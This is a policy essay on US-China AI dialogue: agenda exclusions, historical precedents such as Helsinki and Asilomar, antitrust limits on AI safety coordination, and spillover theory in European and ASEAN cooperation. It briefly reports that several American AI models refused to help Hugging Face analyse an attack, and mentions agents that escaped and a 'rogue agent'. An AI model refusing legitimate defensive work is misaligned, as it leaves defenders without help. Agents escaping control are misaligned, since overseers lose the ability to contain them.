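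MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, reject bargains such as better chips for China in return for limits on its open-source models. They want specialists to exchange methods while each country decides separately what to do, an approach that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel". They take the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as their model because neither president made human control of those weapons conditional on the other's promise.

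Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, takes a position in between. McGuire wants agreements that limit AI development in China and, modestly, in the United States, but would keep export controls out of the talks. Each country would accept limits on its own AI development in exchange for limits on the other's. This would avoid the chip dispute, but the United States could not offer the concession that China has asked for.

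Whether trading chips for verification could work depends heavily on how much China values access to the chips, which the table puts at 6. In December 2025 the United States allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, but according to Khalid, China told its customs officers not to admit the chips and its companies to hold their orders. If Chinese leaders are determined to do without American chips, access might be worth only 3 to them. The package would then leave China at −1, and there would be no deal. But China also objected in November when the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips, so access presumably still has some value, at least until Chinese chips improve.

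The two concessions also differ in how easily a government can reverse them. The United States can't recover a chip it has sold, while China could send the inspectors home the following week. Rented computing power suits a bargain better because the supplier can cut it off if inspections stop. The November US rules restricted this kind of access, which makes it harder to offer as a trial but also gives the United States something new to concede.

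Congress may meanwhile try to obtain some verification without making concessions in return. MacCarthy (2026) notes in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* that the Senate's defence bill includes a measure requiring businesses to track their chips. A chip's location doesn't reveal what anyone trains on it, so verifying training, which would be more useful, would still need China's consent.

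### The three baskets of Helsinki

The best-known historical package is the Helsinki Final Act. The United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and nearly every European state signed it on 1 August 1975, after about two years of formal negotiation. The negotiators sorted the main subjects into three groups, called baskets. The first dealt with security and included respect for existing borders and advance notice of large military manoeuvres. The second covered trade, science, technology and the environment. The third covered contacts between people, such as family reunions and travel, along with information, culture and education.

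The Soviet Union wanted other governments to accept the borders drawn after the Second World War. Western governments had little reason to do so without getting something in return, and they wanted freer movement of people and ideas, which Soviet leaders disliked. Each side accepted text it would probably have refused without the other's concessions. Even the security principles in the first basket included a commitment to human rights.

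The two sides received their gains at different times. The Soviet leaders got their recognition on the day of signing, but the Final Act was not a legally binding treaty, and their government went on restricting travel and speech. In 1976 a group of citizens in Moscow began to monitor whether the government was keeping its promises, and the authorities imprisoned many of them, including the group's founder, Yuri Orlov. The political scientist Daniel Thomas argued in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that the human rights commitments helped to end communist rule by giving dissidents and foreign governments a standard to hold the state to. Economic decline and Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms also mattered, and nobody can say with much precision how much the text contributed.

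So Helsinki is good evidence that linkage can produce a signed agreement between rivals, but weaker evidence that they will carry it out. Failure to carry out the agreement would be a greater risk in a chips-for-verification deal. Western governments could accept waiting years for results on human rights, but a year without inspections could matter a great deal because AI models improve so quickly.

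The agenda was also less comprehensive than its reputation suggests. Negotiators discussed troop reductions separately in Vienna, and the United States and the Soviet Union kept nuclear arms control to themselves. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) uses the Final Act as a precedent for confidence-building measures (limited steps to reduce mistrust) on AI. The notice of manoeuvres was one such measure, and states later expanded it. But participants can easily abandon voluntary measures, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its forces under a successor agreement. The Helsinki measures also came out of a negotiation in which each side was obtaining something else, so copying the measures alone leaves out the rest of the bargain.

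### Who gains from the exclusions

The American political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz gave another reason to distrust a short agenda. Their article "Two Faces of Power" (1962) criticised scholars who measured power by who won open decisions. They argued that people also exercise power when they keep a threatening subject from coming up for decision. Their example was a professor who resolves to attack a policy at the next faculty meeting but then stays silent, perhaps for fear of seeming disloyal. The minutes of that meeting would record no conflict. Bachrach and Baratz advised researchers to ask who benefits from the established limits on debate and who is disadvantaged by them.

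The United States benefits most clearly from the exclusion of chips, because it can keep or tighten its controls without defending them in the AI talks. In May, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*, Bessent doubted that there would be any AI talks if China were ahead. He also said the United States would put its own best practices and values into the rules and then take them to the rest of the world.

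Other exclusions favour China or both countries. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep pressure over open-source models out of the talks, which would protect the way most Chinese developers release their work. They would also leave out Chinese access to the most capable American models, which suits the United States. Without a written commitment on military AI, both armed forces remain free to develop it. This creates some risk for neighbouring countries, which would be near the fighting and have no seat at the talks. Keeping release dates off the agenda gives every developer some freedom, but the public bears part of the risk of a hurried launch.

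A party that benefits from an exclusion didn't necessarily impose it, and an exclusion can be worth accepting even for the party it hurts. China dislikes the controls but still came to New York and Shenzhen. It may have judged that talks without chips were better than no talks, especially when leaders of both American parties wanted tighter controls. Greer also announced the exclusion, unlike the unspoken exclusions that most interested Bachrach and Baratz. Chinese negotiators therefore know which subject the United States refused to discuss and can ask for something in return.

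In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University sensibly advises the two countries to state clearly which sensitive areas are closed to cooperation, but to resist the tendency to keep widening them. A written list with a review date would help, because a government that wanted to extend an exclusion would then have to argue for it.

### Asilomar

Biologists faced a similar choice in February 1975, when about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Biologists had recently learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and many had paused certain experiments because they feared creating a dangerous microbe. The organisers, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, concentrated on laboratory accidents. They set aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes.

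The narrow subject helped the participants agree in less than four days. A debate on weapons would probably have used up much of that time, and the biologists had no authority to settle it. The participants recommended resuming most of the research under precautions matched to the estimated danger, and postponing the most hazardous experiments. One precaution was to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar guidelines in 1976.

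Governments had already negotiated a separate agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect a month after the conference. But it had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union, whose scientists attended Asilomar, was secretly building a large weapons programme that would use genetic engineering. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992. The Asilomar guidelines addressed accidents by careful researchers and did nothing about a government that intended harm.

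Discussing weapons at Asilomar would hardly have exposed the Soviet programme, because the participants could not inspect anything and a Soviet delegate who knew of it could have kept quiet. The greater loss from the exclusion was in what scientists might have done afterwards, such as pressing their governments to add inspections to the convention. Asilomar therefore supports leaving out a subject that the participants can't settle, provided that the other channel works. It is a less helpful guide to bargaining between rivals, since the participants were mostly colleagues who wanted to get back to their experiments.

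### When one dispute holds up the rest

A wide agenda gives every participant more opportunities to block progress. The Helsinki negotiators decided by consensus. In July 1975 Malta, a country of about 300,000 people, used this rule to hold up the final summit until the other governments, including the United States and the Soviet Union, accepted wording on security in the Mediterranean. In a milder case, China's delegation wanted to discuss export controls at the Geneva talks of 2024.

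In November 2026 a scandal tested whether a dispute would spread to the AI talks. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned after reports of a relationship with a suspected Chinese agent. A Bloomberg columnist thought this had ended the remaining hope for AI safety talks, but MacCarthy predicted that the dialogue would survive. It did at least continue the following week, when Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen.

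An American official told the Los Angeles Times that Bessent planned to raise the Nvidia case during his own meetings there (*A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China*, 2026). Bessent was also due to discuss AI testing and the emergency channel with Vice Premier He Lifeng. The plan suggests that an official can raise a grievance without making the rest of the talks depend on it, at least while both leaders want good relations.

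Governments can reduce the danger by separating discussing a subject from linking it to concessions on others. The first argument requires only that rivals discuss what endangers them. Linkage deliberately puts cooperation at risk, because a concession on chips has bargaining value only if the United States can withhold it. Governments could agree to keep the incident channel open whatever happens to tariffs, chips or distillation, and bargain only over subjects where a delay does less harm.

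### When incidents become accusations

Discussing an accident can easily turn into arguing about whose system is worse. After the Hugging Face attack, several leading American models refused to help the company analyse the data because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so Hugging Face used a Chinese model, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2. No Chinese company had suffered from the attack, but the Chinese newspaper Global Times used it to criticise the US. Its article *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* quoted an analyst who said the episode exposed structural flaws in America's closed approach to AI.

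The point was still useful, because safeguards that stop defenders from studying an attack are a problem for any country that relies on similar models. Specialists from both countries could work on it. Discussing accusations may bring out information like this that a more polite exchange would omit.

The deeper difficulty is that rivals may listen in order to exploit what they hear. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in China, argued for dialogue partly because it reveals China's failures and vulnerabilities, and even how to exploit them. A Chinese official who read this would have good reason not to describe any failures. Companies have a similar worry about lawsuits. The SAFE proposal leaves the legal rights of regulators and injured parties intact, and TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity*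 points out that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the records a company had kept to help others learn.

Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests beginning with "selective sharing", in which the two governments exchange limited information and discuss incidents that are already public (China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026)). The Hugging Face attack would be a good first case. OpenAI, the company responsible, and Hugging Face have both published accounts of it, and Delangue has said he believes OpenAI had no malicious intent. American and Chinese specialists could ask what each government would have done if the victim had been in the other country, whom it would have called, and how soon. Neither government would have to reveal anything new, so they would learn little about undisclosed accidents.

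## The case for limiting what rivals discuss at all

Sceptics question whether rivals should talk at all, which supporters of both narrow and wide agendas take for granted. Some fear that talks will give a competitor valuable knowledge, and others suspect that governments use talks to avoid taking other action. Competition lawyers worry that companies meeting about safety may end up agreeing not to compete.

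### What a rival might learn

Trump bluntly expressed the fear of giving away knowledge on 26 September 2026, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, according to CBS News. He put the American lead at a year or more and said some people thought it was two years. He also said that China wanted to stop American progress because China was behind, and that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

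The remark about opening up concerns knowledge that might reach China, while the one about brakes concerns promises to slow down, which could make the United States lose its lead even if no secrets were shared. Exchanging testing methods would raise only the first problem.

Trump is right that the leader has more to lose. A disclosure that saved Chinese developers three months would cut a one-year lead by a quarter, but a shared definition of an incident would save them no time. Trump's government agreed to an incident channel during the same visit, so he presumably didn't mean to refuse every exchange.

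The ratings by Bucknall and colleagues suggest that the danger varies by subject. It also depends largely on whether the partners are confirming a claim or discovering something new. Asking what data a developer used to train a model could reveal a trade secret, whereas checking whether the developer used one particular dataset that both sides already have produces only a yes or a no.

Some parts of a subject can also be more dangerous to discuss than others. A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training, and a thief who copies them has the model. Companies must keep secret how they protect their weights, but Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could develop common standards for security hardware, or ways for an outsider to check the protection without seeing the weights. They add that this work must not expose weaknesses in existing defences.

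A list of approved subjects can't fully control what people learn from one another. Microsoft set up a research laboratory in China in 1998. Its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI, and in 2015 a team from the laboratory introduced a neural network design that advanced AI research everywhere. American companies benefited too, so it is hard to say which country gained more. Official talks involve far fewer people for much less time than a laboratory does, so the leakage should be smaller.

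Refusing official talks also closes only one route by which knowledge can reach a rival. American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries, including on AI safety. The most sensitive knowledge is probably inside companies that don't publish it, but those companies can keep it out of a government dialogue without stopping the talks.

### Talking instead of acting

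Kimmel describes a group of American policymakers who believe that China has little reason to concede anything in direct talks, because long negotiations preserve a status quo it likes. A new dialogue also gives leaders something to announce after an otherwise quarrelsome summit.

The 2015 US–China pledge against stealing trade secrets by hacking is a useful test of this suspicion. Xi and President Barack Obama announced it during Xi's state visit to Washington that September, and it covered only theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The Obama administration had been considering sanctions over such theft. The announcement let both leaders claim a success and made sanctions less likely for a while.

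In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported that successful intrusions by groups it linked to China had dropped by about 90% in two years. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye thought that Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces had contributed to it, as had American exposure of the hackers, including criminal charges against five Chinese officers in May 2014. FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, so some of the decline may have been due to hackers hiding their intrusions better.

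In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China was breaking the agreement. A month later the Justice Department charged two men with a long hacking campaign on behalf of Chinese state security. China denied the accusations. The agreement may have helped keep attacks down for a time, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the charges and the threat of sanctions.

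The wording made compliance hard to judge because the two governments had not promised to stop spying for national security. A hacker who copies the design of an aircraft engine might be working for an air force or for a manufacturer, and a state-owned company may supply both military and civilian customers. The stolen files would be the same in each case, and only the intent would differ. A promise to stay out of hospital networks would be easier to check, although investigators would still have to show who had broken in.

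Even talks that change little can be informative. The 2015 agreement also created a regular ministerial dialogue on cybercrime, where American officials could present cases and see how their counterparts responded. Evasive answers are useful too, because if Chinese officials declined at three consecutive meetings to define a serious AI incident, the United States would have good reason to stop waiting for a definition. China would learn about American intentions in the same way.

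This reply works only if someone keeps track of what the talks achieve. Kimmel suggests that the American government publicly ask companies and scientists which safety efforts would be less successful without the other government's involvement. The answers would help negotiators choose subjects, and outsiders could later compare those answers with what the talks achieved.

Companies can also use talks to put off rules. Trump called the voluntary White House accord "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). His administration has repeatedly rejected sweeping legislation, and a voluntary programme makes that position easier to defend. But not every signatory seems to want delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments and independent testing, and limit how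 fast AI may be used to improve itself.

### When cooperation becomes collusion

American antitrust law rests largely on the Sherman Act of 1890. Some agreements between competitors are illegal whatever the reason for them, including agreements to fix prices, restrict output or divide up customers. Courts judge most others under the *rule of reason*, weighing their benefits to competition against their harm to it.

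Competitors who tell one another their plans can adjust to them without signing anything. Exchanging information is not illegal in itself, but a court may treat it as evidence of an agreement. If two developers each know that the other will launch nothing before June, both can stop hurrying. Their customers then wait longer for a better model and may pay more for the old one.

Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a law-firm analysis, lists threat indicators, model vulnerabilities and incident reports among the safer subjects under antitrust law. It treats release timing, training investment, the pace of innovation, model capabilities and technical standards as riskier. The last two are awkward for a safety forum because developers can hardly warn one another about dangerous models without mentioning what the models can do.

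A company may slow its own work for safety. If several companies agree to slow down, a court could view the agreement as a restriction on output or innovation, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. A good motive may not save the agreement. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court replied that competitors may not decide for themselves that competition is harmful.

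An older case also gives reason to be suspicious of cooperation among rivals. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay introducing them. The companies denied this and settled without a trial. If the accusation was true, none of them had to fear that a competitor would install the devices first.

### The 2026 dispute over an exemption

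In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of AI progress. He acknowledged that some of this coordination would be legally difficult and said the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

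Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, so it has a good reason to want a joint agreement. Antitrust law exists to preserve this fear of losing customers, usually so that companies will make better or cheaper goods, but an AI model developed in a hurry may be neither better nor cheaper.

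OpenAI's Chris Lehane said three days later that the company needed no waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety. Claims Journal reported that he cited airlines as rivals that work together this way. Lehane and Amodei may both have been right, because they were describing different activities. Companies can probably discuss a jailbreak under existing law, but an agreement on how fast to improve their models is much riskier legally.

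Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading developers of seeking a cartel. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to a few dominant firms writing them. One of his examples was American credit-rating agencies. In 1975 the US securities regulator gave three of them official status without publishing criteria for others to earn it. According to Gomez, there were still only three 25 years later, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis.

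Gomez runs a smaller competitor and has an interest in the outcome. The rating agencies are also more relevant to the laboratories' planned standards body than to a waiver for conversations. Still, firms can harm competition without fixing prices. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model clears it. Some of these competitors also have financial ties. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, and Amazon has a stake in Anthropic.

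Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that in his personal opinion people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that asked for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, argued that legitimate safety work needed no exemption because the law didn't prohibit it.

The Justice Department was more open to giving guidance. On 17 September Stanley Woodward, the head of its antitrust division, said the administration was considering whether to update its guidance on sharing cybersecurity information, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. In 2014 the department and the FTC said that properly designed exchanges of technical threat information were unlikely to cause antitrust problems. Woodward offered to meet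 any frontier developer with a concern but said none had asked.

Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by 7 October AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. The request went well beyond a waiver for some conversations. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called it a ruse. The Justice Department does not appear to have issued new guidance by early December.

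Senators Banks and Schiff had already tried to add their narrower antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). As reported, the exemption would not permit an agreement on the pace of development. Schnabel and Crane had argued in August that a bill of this kind would keep legal uncertainty from deterring legitimate work (2026, *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*).

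Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development. Scripps News reported that the alleged slowdown might harm paid subscribers (*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*, 2026). The plaintiffs relied on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark about a waiver and Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026).

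These statements don't prove an agreement, since each company could have decided separately to slow down. But the suit shows that official guidance offers limited protection. Regulators can promise not to bring a case, and courts may consider their views, but only Congress can reliably remove the risk of private suits.

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected the views of antitrust experts on agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help. Several suggested a *business review letter*, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it expects to challenge a plan they have described. One contributor preferred regulation before release. If a law set the pace, as Amodei also proposed in November, companies could obey it without agreeing on a pace among themselves.

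An American exemption would not protect companies in Europe. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) explains, in a discussion of pricing software, that European authorities can act against coordinated conduct or exchanges of information without proving a formal agreement. They have also punished technical cooperation unrelated to prices. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete by cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. AI developers who agreed on a minimum standard of testing could face similar action if they also agreed not to exceed it.

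### Safeguards and what they cost

Rivals can reduce these dangers and still meet. They can limit how shared information is used, as the Frontier Model Forum's agreement does, though this is a weak safeguard if the engineers who hear a warning also build the product. A company could restrict warnings to a separate safety team, but then the engineers best able to fix the flaw might learn of it too late.

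Governments can control what information the other side collects. Under the Open Skies Treaty, a country may inspect a surveillance aircraft before the flight over its territory, or supply the aircraft itself. Similar rules for data centres would protect secrets, but would make it harder for inspectors to notice a violation that nobody had anticipated.

A neutral intermediary can receive reports from each participant and pass on only what the others need. Amodei makes a related proposal that outside evaluators work inside each company with an employee's access. They could check whether a developer was keeping its safety commitments without revealing its methods to competitors. But an organisation that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target for thieves, and the United States and China would struggle to find one that both trusted.

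An intermediary doesn't make collusion legal either. Mayer Brown reports that in February 2026 British authorities began investigating major hotel chains suspected of sharing information through a common data provider. American courts hearing cases about pricing software have asked whether it pools competitors' private information. A safety intermediary would therefore need strict rules about what it accepted, as well as what it passed on.

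Combining several companies' figures can hide individual secrets, but there are very few frontier developers. If three companies report 40 serious jailbreaks between them, a company that found 10 can work out that the other two found 30. Until 2023, American regulators gave hospitals and other healthcare providers a rule of thumb for sharing prices and wages through surveys. An outside party had to run the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, and at least five providers had to contribute, with none accounting for more than a quarter of any figure. Three companies could not meet such a test, and a warning about a jailbreak would be of little use after three months.

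Governments can guard against talks that only delay action by setting a deadline for a specific result while continuing to prepare binding rules. This makes stalling less rewarding, but it may also encourage negotiators to promise something easy to meet the deadline. A government that expects strict rules whatever it concedes also has less reason to concede anything.

Lawyers can approve an agenda in advance and stop a conversation that drifts from a model's flaws to its launch date. Large companies can afford this more easily than small ones. Participants may also speak less freely, and waiting for legal approval could do damage in an emergency. In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face took several days to make official contact after the agents escaped. Lawyers could have prepared for this by agreeing beforehand on what an engineer may tell another company during an attack.

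## Does cooperation spread from easy subjects to hard ones?

People who favor starting with a narrow agenda usually expect cooperation to spread to harder subjects. If they are wrong, the first agenda will probably be close to the final one, and rivals should think harder about what they leave off it.

The expectation that cooperation will spread from easy subjects to hard ones owes much to Ernst Haas, an American political scientist who studied the first years of European integration. In *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), Haas built on David Mitrany's functionalism and tried to explain what would push governments from one subject to the next.

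### Haas's mechanism

Suppose several countries open their markets to one another's steel. A French mill may now sell in Germany, but if German railways charge more to carry French steel than German steel, the mill still can't compete on equal terms. The governments must either coordinate their railway charges too or accept an agreement that doesn't work. Niemann and Schmitter (2009), in *Neofunctionalism*, call this *functional* spillover, in which one task can't succeed without another.

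Haas also expected steelmakers, trade unions and political parties to organise across borders to influence the common European body that now made decisions affecting them. If they liked the results, they would ask it to do more. Leon Lindberg, another early theorist, added that civil servants who met often in joint committees might come to prefer joint solutions. Later writers called these pressures *political* spillover. They used *cultivated* spillover for the work of the common body's own staff, who propose new tasks and arrange deals in which every government gains something.

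Haas at first thought that cooperation spread more or less automatically, but called the process extremely fragile in *International Integration*, an encyclopedia article from the 1960s. When one agreement creates pressure for another, governments may carry on, or decide that the first was a mistake and retreat. Haas also thought that the starting task had to be specific, economically important and impossible to complete without new powers. Uniform road signs would fail this test, because countries can agree on them and stop there. A shared glossary of AI terms might fail it too.

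Haas was explaining how states transfer authority to a new centre, which most AI forums don't attempt. Supporters of these forums need to show only that working together on one subject makes agreement on a harder one more likely. The order of events isn't enough to show this, because the same leaders might have wanted both the earlier cooperation and the harder agreement.

Several outcomes would count against the claim that cooperation spreads from easy subjects to hard ones. Members might cooperate on an easy subject for decades without ever taking up a harder one. They might add only subjects on which their interests already aligned, or tolerate a half-working arrangement rather than extend it. They might also settle a hard subject whenever their leaders wanted to, whether or not their officials had first worked together on an easier one.

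### Coal, steel and the common market

In 1951 Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the treaty creating the European Coal and Steel Community. A new body, the High Authority, would oversee a common market in the two industries and could fine companies that broke the rules. In March 1957 the same six countries signed treaties for a much broader European Economic Community and for joint work on nuclear energy. According to CVCE's *The revival of European integration*, the signing came only 21 months after the conference that revived the project. The dates alone fit what Haas would have predicted.

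The details are less favourable to the idea that cooperation spreads. Alter and Steinberg (2007), in *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community*, found that members regularly ignored the Community's rules. When they opened the common market in February 1953, they abolished tariffs and quotas that were not in force anyway. Governments went on helping their own steel firms, and in 1954 the High Authority admitted that breaking its price rules was more common than obeying them. Railways kept giving local producers a hidden subsidy through their charges. The pressure to extend cooperation to transport was therefore real, but governments tolerated it and rejected a proposal for a transport community.

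The six also did not give the new Economic Community stronger enforcement powers. The High Authority could impose fines, but the new Commission could only ask a court to declare that a government had broken the treaty. In 1959, when Europe had more coal than it could sell, France, West Germany and Italy refused to let the High Authority manage the crisis.

Alter and Steinberg conclude that the coal and steel project did not trigger spillover, though they think it influenced the next treaty. Negotiators used the first treaty as a model and kept a court procedure that later became very important. Governments had also seen that they could restrain the High Authority, which may have made a broader community easier to accept. If so, cooperation spread partly because the first institution was weak, whereas Haas expected success to create demand for more cooperation.

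A later European case supports Haas better. In the 1980s the members planned to let people cross their internal borders without checks. Anyone admitted to one country could then travel to the others, so each had a strong interest in its neighbours' visas, border controls and asylum decisions. Governments began to cooperate on all three, although these are sensitive matters of sovereignty. Niemann and Schmitter stress that officials were convinced these policies were connected to open borders. A functional link has little effect until the people in charge believe in it, which may be why the railway charges had changed so little.

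### Where Europe stopped

The six also tried to combine their armies. In October 1950, after the Korean War began, the French prime minister, René Pleven, proposed a European army that would include German soldiers. The governments signed a treaty for a European Defence Community in May 1952, but the French National Assembly rejected it on 30 August 1954.

The historian Emmanuel Mourlon-Druol gives three reasons why the French parliament rejected the European Defence Community, a plan for a shared European army, in 1954. Stalin had died and the Korean War had ended, so German rearmament seemed less urgent. Opponents of the plan had gained seats in the French parliament. West Germany had also negotiated away the terms that discriminated against it, and those terms had made the original plan easier for French politicians to accept.

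This failure is a poor test of spillover, because coal and steel cooperation was then only about two years old. The next seven decades are a better test. In June 2026 the EU's defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, still counted 27 defence budgets, 27 armed forces and 27 national vetoes, according to *Ukraine should become a full member of the European Defence Union*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. In *Europe's Defense Dilemma*, Fix and Fiott (2026) were still weighing three possible structures: a more European NATO, a defence union inside the EU, and a looser coalition. Economic integration has led to some cooperation on defence. The European Commission, for example, now uses its powers over industry and the single market to help pay for weapons research, but each state still commands its own armed forces.

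Stanley Hoffmann, a leading critic of Haas, argued in 1966 that governments will compromise on technical "low politics" but not on the "high politics" of vital national interests (as summarised in Rosamond 2005, *The Uniting of Europe and the Foundation of EU Studies*). Asylum and border control don't fit neatly into either category. Haas also expected little from defence, writing in the encyclopedia article that it spilled over less readily than common markets did.

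Western Europe could also handle defence in a separate forum. West Germany joined NATO in 1955 and rearmed there, with the United States guaranteeing its neighbours' security. The six countries could build a common market without settling defence among themselves because a stronger ally had largely settled it for them. The United States and China share no such ally, so leaving weapons out of their talks may be riskier than it was for France and West Germany.

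### Consensus and non-interference in South-East Asia

Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand founded ASEAN in 1967. Its members normally decide by consensus. Officials consult privately until no government objects strongly enough to block a proposal. If a government does object that strongly, they usually soften the text or put the subject aside. Members also promise not to interfere in one another's internal affairs.

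These habits reassured governments that had recently quarrelled over borders and insurgencies, but they weaken the pressures Haas described. ASEAN's secretariat has little power to push a reluctant member, and a government can leave a task half finished. Cooperation did spread across economic subjects, and in 1992 the members agreed on a free-trade area. Haas observed that groups of very different states tended to stress sovereignty and non-intervention, and he thought only a sudden sense of common danger was likely to bring them into closer cooperation.

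### The three stages of the ASEAN Regional Forum

In 1994 ASEAN set up a wider security body, the ASEAN Regional Forum (ARF), whose members include the United States, China and Russia. The ARF is an unusually direct test of spillover because its founders wrote down the sequence they expected. In a concept paper for the 1995 meeting, ASEAN called the ARF "young and fragile" and warned against tackling every problem at once. It proposed starting with confidence-building measures, then developing preventive diplomacy (efforts to stop disputes from arising or turning violent), and finally creating mechanisms for resolving conflicts.

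China and other cautious members objected to the last of these and, according to *Does the ARF Build Confidence?* (2015), had "conflict-resolution mechanisms" weakened to "elaboration of approaches to conflicts". The members also agreed to move at a pace comfortable to all of them, so the most reluctant government could set the speed.

Members of the ASEAN Regional Forum (ARF) didn't agree on what preventive diplomacy was until 2001. ASEAN's *Preventive Diplomacy* requires the consent of every party directly involved, so either side of a dispute can keep the ARF out. The ASEAN Regional Forum (2013) later adopted a paper on "moving towards" preventive diplomacy, but the paper still required consensus and an invitation. The members have held many seminars and exercises and written plans for this second stage, but they don't appear to have used the ARF to mediate a live dispute. The third stage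 hasn't developed beyond its mention in the 1995 text.

The fixed order of the stages may itself have slowed progress. Participants at a workshop described by Pacific Forum (2019), a research institute in Hawaii, argued that placing preventive diplomacy between the other two stages had held it back. Some of them counted early warning and crisis management as preventive diplomacy, and governments could begin work on these without first completing a programme of confidence building. A fixed order also lets a reluctant member put off harder subjects by saying that the members don't yet trust one another enough. An AI forum could avoid this by setting a date to discuss a harder subject, regardless of progress on the easier ones.

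### The South China Sea, 2002 to 2026

China claims most of the South China Sea, and Brunei, Malaysia, the Philippines and Vietnam claim parts of it. In 2002 China and the ASEAN states signed a declaration promising restraint, including not settling people on uninhabited reefs and islands. They also listed easier tasks to do in the meantime, such as marine research and search and rescue, and said they would work towards a fuller code of conduct.

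China and ASEAN have been discussing a code of conduct for the South China Sea since 2005, according to the Associated Press (*China and ASEAN make progress on South China Sea pact*). From late 2013, China turned several reefs it already held into large artificial islands, some with military runways. In December 2023, diplomatic sources told the South China Morning Post (*Is Beijing warming to South China Sea code of conduct?*) that the first two rounds of work on the draft had covered only its least controversial parts. By then, the negotiators had agreed to finish the code by 2026.

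They missed that deadline. On 15 November 2026 the Philippine foreign secretary, Theresa Lazaro, announced that negotiators had provisionally agreed on about 80% of the code's paragraphs, up from 77% the day before (The Straits Times' *ASEAN, China reach provisional agreement on 80% of South China Sea code*). They had settled one of four major outstanding issues, how the code would relate to the 2002 declaration, but still disagreed about whether the code would be legally binding and which waters it would cover. CNA's *ASEAN expects South China Sea Code of Conduct negotiations to conclude* reports that ASEAN hopes to finish in 2027.

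The number of paragraphs overstates progress in the South China Sea talks. A well-drafted rule against dangerous manoeuvres does not help at a shoal outside the area the code covers, and a government can ignore the rule more easily if it isn't binding. In Free Malaysia Today's *Tough to cut South China Sea deal with Beijing by 2026* (2025), the Malaysian analyst Thomas Daniel said the result would probably be vague and declaratory. The code is not meant to settle ownership disputes, and confrontations between Chinese and Philippine vessels have become more serious in recent years. After 24 years, cooperation on easier subjects has not brought the claimants much closer on the ones that divide them, though it may have helped to keep them talking.

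### The defence ministers' working groups

ASEAN's defence ministers have a better record. They began meeting in 2006, and in 2010 they brought in eight partners, including the United States, China, India, Japan and Russia. Groups of military specialists do much of the work, on subjects such as disaster relief, military medicine, peacekeeping and maritime security. In 2013 about 3,000 personnel from 18 countries, including American and Chinese troops, practised disaster relief and medical care together in Brunei.

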